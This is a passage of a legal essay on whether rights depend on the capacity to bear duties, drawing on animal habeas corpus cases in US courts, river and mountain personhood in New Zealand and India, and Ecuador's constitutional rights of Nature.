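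Chief Judge Janet DiFiore's majority opinion rests mainly on the claim that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans". The duty argument comes later and in a weaker form. The majority wrote that legal personhood is "often connected" with the capacity for duties, and that animals cannot fulfil legal obligations either individually or collectively. By writing "often", the majority avoided claiming that the capacity is required. It would have reached the same result without this passage. It was at least as worried about the consequences for farms, pets and medical research, and it saw no clear way to decide which species would qualify. It also thought habeas corpus did not fit a request to move Happy from one lawful confinement to another.

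The majority's remarks about companies help show that the capacity for duties explains little about who can use habeas corpus. Companies bear legal duties, but courts have held that they cannot use it because nobody can hold a company in custody.

| | Can perform legal duties? | Human? | Protected by habeas corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A week-old baby | No | Yes | Yes |
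| A company | Yes, through its staff | No | No |
| Happy | No | No | No |

For this right, being human matches the outcome in all four rows, while the capacity for duties matches it in only two. The company is an odd case because it has no body to lock up, but the baby alone shows that the capacity isn't necessary for having the right.

Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent is the most direct judicial attack on the duty argument. He thought his colleagues had confused the power to *confer* rights with the ability to *hold* them. Humans can give rights to elephants even though elephants can't give rights to anyone. He quoted Hohfeld on correlativity and observed that the holder of a right need not have any duty. On social contract theory, he noted that babies and profoundly disabled adults cannot agree to a contract. Their membership in the human species doesn't solve this problem, because the theory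 does not let some members of a species agree on behalf of the others.

Wilson was less careful when he argued that animals already have many rights. He inferred from the American law against capturing bald eagles that eagles have a right not to be captured. But people may owe this duty to the public, or to nobody in particular, as with a driver's duty to carry a licence.

He also had a blunt explanation of why children have rights: society wants them to. This disposes of the duty argument, but the majority could accept it and answer that New York has not yet wanted the same for elephants. It also makes a baby's rights look like a gift from adults, which many people who agree with Wilson about Happy would hate to say. (Judge Jenny Rivera, who also dissented, based the elephant's claim on autonomy, according to the majority, and babies don't have much of that.)

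### Colorado, Michigan and Hawaiʻi

The Colorado Supreme Court decided *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) by interpreting a statute, and the duty argument played no real part. Six justices rejected a habeas corpus petition for five elderly African elephants, and the seventh did not participate. Colorado's habeas statute refers to a "person", which the court concluded meant a human being. It reasoned that lawmakers would have been explicit if they had intended something as drastic as letting elephants sue.

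In its opinion, the court mentions duties only when it summarises other cases. In one of these, a Connecticut appeals court held in 2019 that three elephants, Beulah, Minnie and Karen, lacked standing (the right to bring a case at all) because they could not bear the duties required by the social compact behind the state's constitution. The Connecticut court also based its holding on the absence of any sign that habeas corpus was meant for animals.

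In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2025), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that seven chimpanzees at a private roadside zoo were not persons who could seek habeas corpus. It relied first on the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who divided persons into humans and corporations and treated animals as property. It added that any major change to Michigan's common law should come from the state's supreme court. The court used the duty argument only as a fallback, and the chimpanzees would have lost without it. It said that it would have refused to change the law anyway, because a person must be able to give up some natural liberty and submit to the community's laws, and chimpanzees "are incapable of making this exchange" (quoted in Mondaq's *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another Personhood Case*).

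The Michigan Supreme Court declined to take the case in July 2026. Its order, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), explains the decision in one sentence and decides nothing about chimpanzees or duties. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, and much of her opinion is about the social contract. She cited a brief by the philosophers Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner, who say that no classical theorist of the social contract based basic rights on the ability to bear duties. John Locke, for example, thought that people had natural rights before there was any government, and that governments exist to protect them.

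Thomas Hobbes offers the Michigan judges better support, but his argument also excludes some humans. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that there is no law over children and madmen, any more than over animals, because they were never able to make a covenant. Welch took this as a reason to reject the argument, since it would deny habeas corpus to humans who can't make decisions for themselves. A judge who wants infants to have rights has to reject the same part of Hobbes's argument that would exclude chimpanzees.

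Hawaiʻi's intermediate appeals court relied on the Michigan appeals ruling in January when it ruled against two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026). Hawaiʻi's supreme court agreed in June to hear the elephants' case, which was still pending when the group filed its motion in August.

### Persons that belong to no such kind

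Infants fail the duty requirement if it applies to each individual's ability to perform duties, but pass if it applies to kinds. Companies are then harder to include, because a company does not belong to a species whose healthy adults have moral judgement. The 2014 judges accepted companies for a different reason, which was that they bear duties in exchange for their rights.

One could combine the two tests and say that a being may have rights if it can bear duties itself or if it belongs to a kind whose healthy adults can. This gives the results the courts wanted, since it includes babies and companies and excludes Tommy and Happy. But the two halves have unrelated justifications. A company qualifies because it gives something in return, while a baby, who gives nothing in return, qualifies because of her species. If reciprocity is the reason for the requirement, the second half is an exception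 to it, and we still have to explain why the exception covers all humans and no one else.

The first half is also easier to pass than it looks. A company performs its duties only through its staff, and New Zealand's parliament used the same method for a river, which has legal liabilities although it has no mind and belongs to no species. Defenders may say, as the majority did in Happy's case, that a company is a means by which humans act, so its duties fall on humans. That is a reasonable view of companies, but an elephant's guardian would also be human, and a legislature could make the elephant's property liable for damage the elephant caused. The 2014 court treated the inability to bear duties as a fact about chimpanzees, but it depends largely on which legal arrangements New York has chosen to make.

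A legislature may still decide to reserve rights for humans and their organisations. The worry about where to stop once elephants have rights is a serious argument for that choice, but it doesn't depend on whether a rights-holder can bear duties.

The courts said that a being without the capacity for duties cannot have rights, which doesn't imply that a being with duties must get them. Legal duties on AI agents would therefore not entitle them to rights under this requirement alone. But the courts also described rights as what society gives in return for accepting duties. On that view, an AI agent that carries out its duties seems to have a claim to rights.

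## Rivers whose legal status includes duties: New Zealand and India

Section 14 of the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gives the Whanganui River "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". The river is therefore not an example of something that has rights but no duties, though it is often cited as one, alongside newborn babies.

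The river's duties are easy to overlook, because most people who write about the river want to know how well the law protects it. Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, mention its duties and liabilities along with its rights, but they consider its ability to defend itself in court most important. The legal status that gives the river this ability also lets other people sue it.

An Indian court gave similar duties to the Ganga and the Yamuna in 2017, and the state government then asked who would have to compensate flood victims. New Zealand's Parliament had largely settled such questions in advance, but the Indian judges had not.

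### How the Whanganui became a person

The Whanganui runs 290 kilometres from the middle of the North Island to the Tasman Sea. Māori tribes, or iwi, lived along it long before Europeans arrived. In 1840, Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi, and settlers came to assume that the Whanganui iwi no longer owned the river. The iwi never accepted this and have asserted their claim since 1873.

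Collins and Esterling describe the 2017 Act as a compromise. The iwi did not get ownership of the river, but the Crown, meaning the New Zealand government, transferred its parts of the riverbed to the river itself. As a legal person the river is called Te Awa Tupua, which the Act describes as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements.

This differs from the exchange of rights for duties that the judges in Tommy's case had in mind, because nobody asked the river to accept anything and its rights don't depend on its behaviour. The duties probably came with the legal form. New Zealand's Parliament had already used almost the same words for Te Urewera, a former national park, and the explanatory note to its *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill* (2013) compared that arrangement to a company. Companies have duties and liabilities, so it makes sense that an entity modelled on one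 has them too.

Māori ideas about the river also involve duties, but mainly duties that people owe to the river. The Act lists four values that express the river's essence. One is that the iwi have a responsibility to the river and its health, which Collins and Esterling connect with *kaitiakitanga*, an obligation to nurture and care. Another is that the river sustains the communities along it. This describes what the river does and is hard to read as a duty not to flood anyone.

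### What the river can owe

Section 14 makes the river eligible to have duties but does not list them. Particular duties come from other laws and from events, which Hohfeld called "operative facts".

Tax is the clearest example. Te Pou Tupua, the office that acts for the river, counts as the same person as the river for tax purposes, and the law treats the river's income as the office's income. But the Whanganui Act also makes the two "jointly and severally liable", so the tax authority can demand the whole amount from either. They will rarely owe income tax, because nearly all their income is exempt. The exception is money spent on something unrelated to the office's job. If Te Pou Tupua spent $50,000 this way, the law would treat it as having earned $50,000, and the river would also be liable for the tax.

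When the river received the Crown's parts of the riverbed, it also took over existing agreements about them. Suppose the Crown had given a company a ten-year licence to dig gravel there. The licence continues on its old terms, and the law treats Te Pou Tupua as the party that granted it. The company has a claim-right to keep digging until the licence expires. The matching duty to let it dig most plausibly belongs to the river, since Te Pou Tupua acts as landowner on the river's behalf.

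Parliament removed some other duties that normally come with owning land. Most New Zealand landowners pay rates, a local property tax, but the river pays none on its bed.

Many of the duties in the Act belong to Te Pou Tupua and not to the river, just as a guardian's duty to act for a baby belongs to the guardian. Te Pou Tupua must, for example, act in the river's interests and publish an annual report with audited accounts for itself and for the river. But the tax rule and section 14 make the river itself liable, either alongside Te Pou Tupua or in its own name.

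### The two people who act for the river

Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the nominators appoint both jointly. Under the Whanganui Act, the office is the "human face" of the river. It performs the river's duties in the river's name, as an adult guardian does when filing a baby's tax return.

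It is less clear who owes the river's debts. Section 21 makes Te Pou Tupua "responsible for the liabilities of Te Awa Tupua", which could mean at least two things. Te Pou Tupua may only have to pay the debts from the river's money, as a guardian pays a baby's tax from the baby's account. Or it may owe them too, as a British parent can become liable for an infant's unpaid tax.

The tax rule fits the second meaning, because it makes both the river and the office liable. Schedule 5 fits it too, because it covers what happens when Te Pou Tupua "has a liability" from acting for the river and can't meet it. But section 14 describes the liabilities as the river's own and has Te Pou Tupua take responsibility for them on the river's behalf. The difference may not matter much to a creditor, since the fund that the Act creates belongs to the river and the office only administers it.

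The two people who hold the office of Te Pou Tupua have more protection than the office itself. Neither is personally liable for acts or omissions in that role, provided they relate to the office's functions and were in good faith. If the office-holders approve a badly designed repair in good faith and a neighbour's bank collapses, the neighbour can't recover damages from them personally. An office-holder who approved the repair in return for a bribe would not have this protection.

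The law protects company directors in a broadly similar way. The protection is understandable, since few people would agree to speak for a river if every mistake could bankrupt them. But it also means that a creditor who can't collect from the river or the office usually can't collect from the people who made the decision either. Even if Kurki is right that the river itself holds no rights, its legal status separates its debts from those of the people who speak for it.

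### A river that owns some of its bed and none of its water

The river needs assets to pay anything. Section 41 of the Whanganui Act gave the river full ownership of the parts of its bed that the Crown had owned, including the Crown's gravel, sand and shingle. The transfer excluded roads, railway infrastructure and structures such as bridges, and private owners kept their parts of the bed unless they chose to give them up.

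Under section 46, the river did not acquire ownership of its water. As Collins and Esterling explain, the common law doesn't allow anyone to own water in a river. A farm or power company that wants to take water doesn't need Te Pou Tupua's consent, although the authority that grants the permit may treat Te Pou Tupua as an affected party. Collins and Esterling rightly find this odd. The legal person is the whole river, including its water, but it owns only part of the riverbed.

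Even that land is of limited use to a creditor, because the river may not sell or mortgage the part that came from the Crown while it remains riverbed. The river can grant leases for less than thirty-five years, and the restriction on sales does not cover the minerals it received, so rent and gravel could bring in some money.

The river also has a fund, Te Korotete, to support its health and well-being. The Crown contributed $30 million, but Te Pou Tupua must distribute it through competitive grants. It may use donations from others and the fund's investment income more freely, including for its own costs in acting for the river. Those costs could presumably include compensation that the river owed as a landowner, but the Act doesn't explicitly mention this.

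Section 56 and Schedule 5 then remove four kinds of liability connected with the land that came from the Crown:

- cleaning up old contamination, if it happened while the Crown held the land
- structures that were already on the bed at the time of the transfer
- activities that someone had already authorised by then
- public access to the river and use of it, including by boat

The Crown keeps any liabilities it already had for the first three, and for plants attached to the bed. It also remains liable for its own earlier decisions as landowner. If a sawmill poisoned the bed in 1975 while the Crown held it, the river doesn't have to pay for the clean-up. The liabilities the Crown keeps don't include harm from something new, such as a landing stage that Te Pou Tupua builds next year.

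These exclusions don't apply to land that the river acquires from private owners. A farmer who owned part of the riverbed could try to get rid of a collapsing bridge by offering that land to the river. But the transfer requires the written agreement of Te Pou Tupua, the river's guardian, who can refuse it, as a Roman guardian could refuse a risky inheritance for a ward.

If Te Pou Tupua can't meet a liability connected with the former Crown land, it must notify two government ministers and the trustees of the Whanganui iwi. They must consider the proposals that follow, but they don't have to help. Like the five-year-old in *Garratt*, the river can therefore owe compensation to someone who will never receive it.

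### A forest and a mountain

Te Urewera, the forested homeland of the Tūhoe people, gained its legal status first. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Urewera Act 2014* turned a national park into a legal entity that, according to the bill's explanatory note, would "effectively own itself". Ruru (2014), in *Tūhoe-Crown settlement*, calls the Act legally revolutionary. The wording about liability is more ordinary. Te Urewera has the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, but a Board performs the duties and, with a few exceptions, is responsible for the liabilities. Tūhoe trustees now appoint six of the Board's nine members.

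Te Urewera has a shorter list of exceptions than the river. It is exempt from local property tax and certain fire levies, and the Crown must deal with contamination from when it owned the land. The Crown also kept the huts and other improvements it owned there.

Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast of the North Island, became a legal person with its companion peaks in 2025. RNZ (2025) reported that it was the third natural feature in New Zealand to receive this kind of status. 1News reported in *Te Kāhui Tupua* (2025) that MPs commended the bill unanimously. The *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025* gives the mountains "responsibilities" as well as duties and liabilities.

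In practice, however, the mountains owe less than the river. Section 35 makes the Crown answerable for existing and *future* liabilities that come from owning the national park land, including those connected with contamination, water, wildlife, structures and visitors, whereas the Whanganui exclusions mostly concern problems that existed before the transfer. Although the list of what such an entity can owe grew by one word between 2017 and 2025, Parliament moved much of the actual liability back to the government.

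| | Te Urewera (2014) | Whanganui River (2017) | Taranaki Maunga (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs its duties? | A board, now of nine people | Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people | Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi, a body of eight people |
| Who is liable as landowner for contamination from the Crown's time? | The Crown | The Crown | The Crown |
| And for contamination after the transfer? | Te Urewera, through its Board | The river, through Te Pou Tupua | The Crown, on national park land |
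| Who pays local property tax on the land? | Nobody | Nobody | The Crown, on national park land |
| Must the government pay debts that the entity can't? | No, but it may help | No, but it may help | No, but it may help |

Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi can also set up a company to manage the mountains' other assets, with the mountains as its only shareholder. The company must ensure that liabilities arising from its management are paid, and a builder it fails to pay could sue it. Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi doesn't have to put any money into the company.

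### The Ganga and the Yamuna as minors

On 20 March 2017, the day the Whanganui Act received royal assent, two judges of the High Court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganga (the Ganges) and the Yamuna to be legal persons. The case, *Salim v. State of Uttarakhand*, had begun with a resident's complaint about illegal building beside the Ganga. The judges gave the rivers and their tributaries the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person".

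The judges relied on Indian law about Hindu deities. A temple idol can own property, which a human manager looks after much as a guardian manages property for a child. Among the precedents they cited was a 1969 decision of India's Supreme Court, which held that a deity can owe income tax through its managers. So the judges modeled a river with rights on an entity that could already have duties, with humans to perform them and property to pay from.

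The court named three officials to act *in loco parentis* ("in the place of a parent") for the two rivers: the director of the national programme for cleaning up the Ganga, Uttarakhand's chief secretary (its most senior civil servant) and the state's chief lawyer. The judges were in effect treating the rivers as minors. But they set up no fund, transferred no land, did not limit the rivers' liabilities and gave the officials no protection like that given to Te Pou Tupua.

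Uttarakhand's government appealed, asking whether flood victims could now sue the chief secretary for damages and whether the state would have to pay. It also pointed out that the rivers flow through other states, where its officials have no authority. In July 2017 the Supreme Court stayed the order, suspending it without ruling on whether a river can be a person or owe anything.

The state's fear was probably exaggerated. The order gave the rivers the liabilities of a living person, and a living person isn't normally liable for damage caused by rain. But the judges hadn't explained what the rivers' liabilities were, so it is understandable that a chief secretary did not want a lawsuit to settle the question.

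The judges probably also gave the word "duties" little thought. In 2018, the same High Court declared the entire animal kingdom to be legal entities with the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person". It is difficult to think of a duty that the judges could have had in mind for the animals of Uttarakhand, and New York's judges had refused to free a chimpanzee because it could not bear duties. The phrase looks like a formula, which is weak evidence that a court expects the entity to owe anything. The New Zealand statutes are much better evidence, because Parliament would have had no reason to exclude four kinds of liability if it thought a river could have none.

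### Stone's proposal to make rivers pay

The idea that a river might have to pay for damage from its floods is older than these laws. Christopher Stone, an American law professor, argued in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) that natural objects should have legal rights and that guardians should sue on their behalf. If a factory poisoned a stream, the compensation would go into a trust fund for the stream, which the guardian would use to repair the damage.

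Stone added in brackets that natural objects might then be liable too. Rivers drown people and ruin crops, and forest fires spread to towns. If a natural object had a trust fund, victims could be paid from it. He noted that this would narrow the "act of God" defence, which excuses a defendant when a natural event that nobody could reasonably have prevented caused the harm.

Stone suggested that a river might pay for a natural event itself, even if its guardian had done everything right. That goes well beyond New Zealand law, because section 14 gives the Whanganui the liabilities of an ordinary legal person, who can use the act-of-God defence.

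He acknowledged the difficulty of deciding what is responsible when the Nile overflows: the river, the mountains, the snow, or the whole water cycle. This matters less if liability only determines which fund pays. The fund would then pay for the river much as French parents pay for a blameless child. But it does matter if liability is justified on the ground that the river did the harm, because that requires some way of separating the river from the weather.

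Another problem is that the money in Stone's scheme comes mainly from people who have damaged the river. Flood victims of a badly polluted river could expect compensation from its large fund, while those of a clean river would get nothing. Payments to flood victims would also leave less for repairing the river, which is what the money was for.

Liability would also affect the guardian's behaviour, since the guardian, unlike the river, can respond to the threat of a lawsuit. If flood claims used up the fund, a guardian might sensibly decide to straighten the channel and raise the banks, which could harm the wetlands and fish it was supposed to protect. Te Pou Tupua has less reason to do this, because it has to protect the river's health and the river doesn't have to pay for every flood.

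### A flooded farm in both countries

Suppose Ruth keeps cattle beside the Whanganui. After three days of heavy rain, the river floods and destroys fences and animals worth $200,000.

If rain was the only cause, it's hard to see what duty anyone has breached. The river is now a person, but flooding Ruth's land was not its act. In law it acts through Te Pou Tupua, just as a company acts through its staff, and Te Pou Tupua did not flood the farm. The river doesn't own the water either. So it probably owes Ruth nothing, and the question of who pays doesn't arise.

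Now suppose gravel had been building up for two years on a part of the bed that the river owns, pushing the current towards Ruth's farm. She warned Te Pou Tupua twice. A digger could have removed the gravel for $15,000, but the two office-holders never got around to arranging it. Without the gravel, the water would have stayed off her land.

Ruth now has a much better case, because she can sue the river as a careless neighbour. The leading decision on natural dangers is *Goldman v. Hargrave*, which the Privy Council in London decided in 1966, when it was the final court of appeal for both Australia and New Zealand. Lightning had set fire to a tall tree on a man's land in Australia. He cut the tree down but left it to burn itself out, and the wind carried the fire to his neighbours' land. The judges held him liable because a landowner who knows about a natural danger to the neighbours must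 take reasonable steps against it. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the landowner can afford.

A New Zealand court might well apply the same principle to gravel in a river. If it did, the river, as owner of the bed, would owe Ruth compensation. The duty would have been to remove the gravel, and only Te Pou Tupua could have done that for the river. Flood damage isn't among the four liabilities that Schedule 5 excludes. The two office-holders would pay nothing themselves if they had delayed in good faith.

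The money would have to come from whatever Te Pou Tupua can spend, such as the fund's investment income, rent or gravel sales. If that came to $60,000, Te Pou Tupua would have to tell the ministers and the iwi's trustees about the $140,000 shortfall, and Ruth would have to hope they agreed to help. The river's lack of money might also weaken her claim earlier, since under *Goldman* a landowner with little money may not have to do as much. Germany's fairness rule for children can have a similar effect.

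Small changes in the facts would change the result. If the gravel had collected behind a wall built before the transfer, the exclusion for existing structures might protect the river from liability, and Ruth would have to claim against the Crown or the wall's owner. The regional council kept its own powers and duties over the river, so she might have a claim against it too. If her farm were below Taranaki Maunga, beside a stream that flooded from national park land, the Crown would probably be responsible for any liability the mountain had as landowner.

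If the farm were on the bank of the Ganga and the March 2017 order were in force, the river should again owe nothing for damage caused by rain alone, although the state was plainly not confident of that. If the three officials had ignored a dangerous gravel bank, the river might owe Ruth compensation, but it would have no money under the order to pay her. She would presumably sue the state, which employed two of the officials and could have removed the gravel. She could have done that before the river became a legal person, so adding the river as a debtor would not have got her any more money.

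| | Does the river owe Ruth after rain alone? | Does it owe her if its guardian ignored the gravel? | Who should have removed the gravel? | What could pay her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui Act | Probably not | Probably, if the bed and gravel are the river's | Te Pou Tupua | The river's income, then any help that ministers and trustees agree to give |
| Uttarakhand order, if in force | Probably not, but the state feared so | Possibly | The three officials | Nothing of the river's, so perhaps the state |
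| Stone's proposal | Yes, if the river has a fund | Yes, if the river has a fund | The guardian | The trust fund |

In each of these schemes, the river can have duties without understanding anything, and humans perform them. The schemes differ most over payment, which also worried Uttarakhand's government. A legislature that wants to avoid claims from flood victims can leave out the duties, as Ecuador's constitution does for Nature.

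## Ecuador's constitution: rights for Nature and duties for everyone else

Ecuador's 2008 constitution was the first to give Nature rights, and it imposes no duties on Nature. It has no equivalent of New Zealand's formula of "rights, powers, duties, and liabilities", and it creates no office like Te Pou Tupua to which a farmer could send a claim for flood damage. Nature in Ecuador is therefore a better example of rights without duties than the Whanganui River, and probably than infants, who can owe tax.

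### The articles on Nature

Article 10 names persons, communities, peoples and nations as holders of rights. It then adds that Nature "shall be the subject of those rights that the Constitution recognizes for it", in the English text of *Ecuador 2008 (rev. 2021)* (2008). So Nature has only the rights that other articles give it, whereas people may also have unlisted rights that follow from their dignity.

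Ecuador's constitution sets out Nature's rights in Articles 71 to 74, which Constitute Project's *Ecuador 2008 (rev. 2015)* (2008) reproduces in English. Under Article 71, Nature, or Pacha Mama (an Andean name often translated as Mother Earth), has a right to respect for its existence and to the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Anyone can call on the authorities to enforce these rights.

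Article 72 gives Nature a right to restoration, which is separate from any compensation for people who depend on the damaged ecosystem. Suppose an oil company's pipeline leaks into a river. Fishers downstream lose $80,000 in income, and cleaning the river would cost $2 million. The company can't settle the matter by paying the fishers, because Nature would still have a right to have the river restored, even if the fishers all moved away.

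Article 73 imposes duties without mentioning a right. It requires the State to restrict activities that might lead to the extinction of species, the destruction of ecosystems or the permanent alteration of natural cycles. It also forbids anyone to introduce organisms or materials that might definitively alter the country's genetic heritage.

Article 74 gives people a right to benefit from the environment and its natural wealth, so farming and fishing don't violate Nature's rights merely by using the environment.

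The duties that correspond to Nature's rights are mostly elsewhere in the constitution. Article 11 makes respect for constitutional rights the State's supreme duty, and Article 83 requires Ecuadorians to respect the rights of Nature. Foreigners in the country have the same duties.

None of these articles requires anything of Nature. Article 83 lists seventeen duties of Ecuadorians, including not being lazy, paying taxes and raising their children. The constitution's later chapter on the environment regulates the State and people who cause damage, and imposes no duties on Nature either.

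The constitution also does not call Nature a legal person. Article 10 lists persons separately from Nature, and Article 72 mentions natural and legal persons only as parties that may have to pay compensation. The philosopher Kramm accordingly distinguishes a "nature's rights" model from a "legal personhood" model in *A Tale of Two (and More) Models of Rights of Nature*. But Nature in Ecuador is still a legal person in the broad sense used so far.

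### Who owes something to Nature

Most environmental law already imposes duties that benefit forests and rivers. A ban on dumping waste protects a river whether or not the river has rights. Ecuador might therefore seem to have only relabeled existing duties as rights, much as Judge Wilson, in his dissent about Happy the elephant, inferred rights for eagles from a ban on catching them.

The legal scholar Burgers, in *Private Rights of Nature*, thinks rights of nature differ in substance from ordinary environmental law. Ordinary environmental law protects nature as a public interest, and it tends to tolerate damage until the damage threatens the wider system on which people depend. Rights of nature treat a particular forest as having an interest of its own, which is harmed when the forest is lost even if the loss makes no measurable difference to the global climate. A dispute about the forest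 can then resemble one between two neighbours, in which one has wronged the other and must put things right.

Article 72 supports her interpretation, because a separate right to restoration would be pointless if the company had duties only to the fishers. In the earlier notation, the fishers have the claim-right R(fishers, company, pay), and Nature has the claim-right R(Nature, company, restore). The company owes a corresponding duty to each.

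Article 72 doesn't specify who must restore Nature, so it is less helpful when nobody caused the damage. If a volcano buries the river in ash, there is no polluter to sue. Under correlativity, Nature has a claim-right to restoration only if someone has a duty to provide it. Judges would therefore have to decide whether the State has a duty to dig the river out or whether Nature has no claim-right in this case, despite the article's general wording.

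### A mayor sues for a cloud forest

Los Cedros is a cloud forest of about 6,400 hectares in the canton of Cotacachi, in northern Ecuador. It is home to spider monkeys, spectacled bears and more than 200 endangered species. The government made it a protected forest in 1994, but in March 2017 the mining ministry granted the state mining company ENAMI two metal-mining concessions covering about two-thirds of it. In December, the environment ministry approved the first stage of exploration, using a type of permit meant for projects with little environmental impact.

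The Corte Constitucional del Ecuador's *Sentencia No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021), which resulted from this permit, shows how a claim on Nature's behalf works. In November 2018, the mayor of Cotacachi and the municipality's lawyer sued the environment minister and the head of ENAMI. They brought the claim for the municipality, which appeared in Nature's name but also relied on the rights of local people. The municipality didn't need to be appointed as guardian, because Article 71 allows anyone to bring such a claim.

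The first judge dismissed the case in eight days as a purely administrative matter. In June 2019, the provincial court cancelled the permit, but only because the government hadn't consulted the surrounding communities. Sources differ on how it handled Nature's claim. According to *El impacto de los derechos de la naturaleza* (2024), a study by the TERRA and MOTH programmes at New York University's law school, the provincial court did not assess the claim. According to a filing published by the Corte Constitucional del Ecuador, the provincial court rejected it because Los Cedros was not in an officially protected area. If the filing is right, the provincial judges treated a right of all Nature as if it applied only in protected areas.

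The Constitutional Court chose the case for review and decided it on 10 November 2021, by seven votes to two. It relied on Nature's two rights in Article 71, to exist and to regenerate its natural cycles. The ministry and ENAMI replied that the project had caused no damage because it was still in its first phase of exploration.

The court answered with the precautionary principle, which requires the State to act against a risk of grave and irreversible harm even if scientists are unsure that the harm will occur. Nobody knew what mining would do to the species that live only in Los Cedros, and one could have gone extinct before there was proof of harm.

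Enrique Herrería Bonnet, one of the seven judges in the majority, agreed with the result but worried about this reasoning. He argued that scientists are never completely certain about a project's effects, so if uncertainty were enough to block a project, the State would have to forbid almost everything. He thought judges should instead ask whether there are plausible signs that the project could cause extinction, destroy an ecosystem or permanently alter natural cycles, and he found such signs at Los Cedros. His objection matters for later cases because it concerns how much the State owes Nature when the evidence is weak.

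The court found the environment ministry in breach. The ministry had violated the forest's rights, the right to water, and the communities' right to be consulted. Its main orders were:

- nobody may mine or carry out other extractive activity in the forest
- the permit for exploration and the related water permits remain void
- ENAMI and its partners must stay out, remove anything they built and pay for any replanting
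- the ministry must promote a management plan, drawn up with local communities and scientists, within six months
- the ministry must change its rules on permits within a year

Every order is addressed to a human institution. The forest won the case and had to do nothing in return.

The forest's own rights support a lasting ban on mining, regardless of what the neighbouring communities think. The provincial court had already cancelled the permit for lack of consultation, but the ministry could have held a proper consultation and then issued a new one. Under Ecuadorian law, even majority opposition in the communities wouldn't automatically have stopped it. The communities' right to water also supports part of the ban, but most directly only where mining threatens water that people use.

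### What the companies and the ministry did next

NYU TERRA & MOTH checked how far the government and companies had obeyed the orders by June 2024. The researchers visited the forest in October 2022 and May 2024, interviewed people involved and reviewed documents. They scored each order from 1 (the responsible party acted against the order) to 5 (full compliance).

ENAMI and its Canadian partner, Cornerstone, received a 5. They had abandoned exploration, and no mining infrastructure remained. The companies didn't have to replant anything, because they had cleared only trails and temporary camps. By 2023, the forest had largely grown back over the trails and camps.

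The ministry did worse. It published a management plan in November 2022, and NYU TERRA & MOTH gave the plan's content a 4 and the drafting process a 3, partly because the ministry used information from the forest's scientific station but resisted crediting the station. By mid-2024, the ministry had carried out none of the actions the plan assigned to it. A citizens' oversight body, meant to monitor the ministry, ended its term without producing a report, after some of its member communities disagreed about mining.

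These researchers promote rights of nature and chose to study a famous victory, so we can't infer from their findings how an average judgment turns out. But they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the ministry's failures. The pattern is also plausible, because a company can comply with an order to stay out by doing nothing, while a ministry that must manage a forest needs staff, money and patience for years.

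The distinction between owing, performing and paying applies here too, but the duties are always owed to Nature. The ministry owes the forest protection, and officials have to provide it. The companies would have paid for replanting. When the ministry neglects the plan, the forest can't complain, so its right depends in practice on someone else being willing to go back to court.

### How often Nature wins

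The best-known count of Ecuadorian cases comes from the political scientists Craig Kauffman and Pamela Martin. In *Can Rights of Nature Make Development More Sustainable?* (2017), they compared thirteen lawsuits that invoked Nature's rights to see why some succeeded and others failed. Ten succeeded, which is a high rate, but thirteen is a small number of lawsuits for a right that anyone in the country can enforce.

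The rate is also a poor guide to the next case, because people choose which lawsuits to bring and the government brought some of the successful ones. In 2011, for example, it invoked Nature's rights against illegal gold miners in the north, and soldiers destroyed their machinery. Two years later, a judge refused to stop Mirador, a large open-pit copper mine that the government supported. Kramm describes the early experience in Latin America as mainly negative because rights of nature competed with national plans to extract resources. That description and the ten wins out of thirteen could both be true if Nature tended to lose the cases in which the most money was at stake.

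Los Cedros matters partly because it doesn't fit that pattern. The defendants were a ministry and a state company, and the project was a mine. Rosales Escobar and Uchuary Jiménez (2025), in *Derechos de la naturaleza y extractivismo en áreas protegidas*, call the judgment a milestone in defending ecosystems against extraction. The Constitutional Court also decided cases about mangroves and rivers around the same time.

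In January 2022, Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled on Estrellita, a woolly monkey. Officials had seized her from the woman who had kept her for eighteen years, and the monkey died in a zoo soon afterwards. The woman had asked for habeas corpus, as Tommy's lawyers did in New York. The court held that a wild animal can have rights because it is part of Nature, and that Estrellita's had been violated. The argument that defeated Tommy, that a being without duties cannot have rights, did not apply because the constitution had already given rights to Nature without asking for duties in return.

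### The referendum of November 2025

Ecuador nearly reopened this arrangement in 2025. In July, President Daniel Noboa ordered the environment ministry to merge with the ministry for energy and mines, so a single ministry would have to protect Los Cedros while promoting mining elsewhere. The judges had told the two ministries to coordinate their permits in the 2021 judgment, but they presumably did not intend a merger.

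Noboa also asked voters to approve a constituent assembly, an elected body that would write a new constitution. This threatened Nature's rights more than an ordinary amendment would have. Article 84 forbids constitutional amendments that endanger recognised rights, and the rules on amendments and partial reforms contain similar limits, but a constituent assembly could have started again and kept, weakened or dropped the chapter on Nature. Voters would then have had to approve the new text in another referendum.

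On 16 November 2025, roughly three in five voters rejected the proposed constituent assembly, so the 2008 constitution, including Articles 10 and 71 to 74, remained in force going into 2026. The result is not clear evidence that Ecuadorians value Nature's rights, because the ballot also included unpopular proposals such as allowing foreign military bases, and many people were voting on President Noboa himself.

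### The Mar Menor, a person without listed duties

Spain's parliament did use the words that Ecuador avoided, in a law on the Mar Menor, a large saltwater lagoon on the coast of Murcia in the south-east. Fertiliser from nearby farms fed algae in the lagoon, the water lost its oxygen, and masses of dead fish washed up on the beaches in 2019 and 2021. More than 600,000 people signed a petition for the law, and parliament passed it as Law 19/2022 in September 2022.

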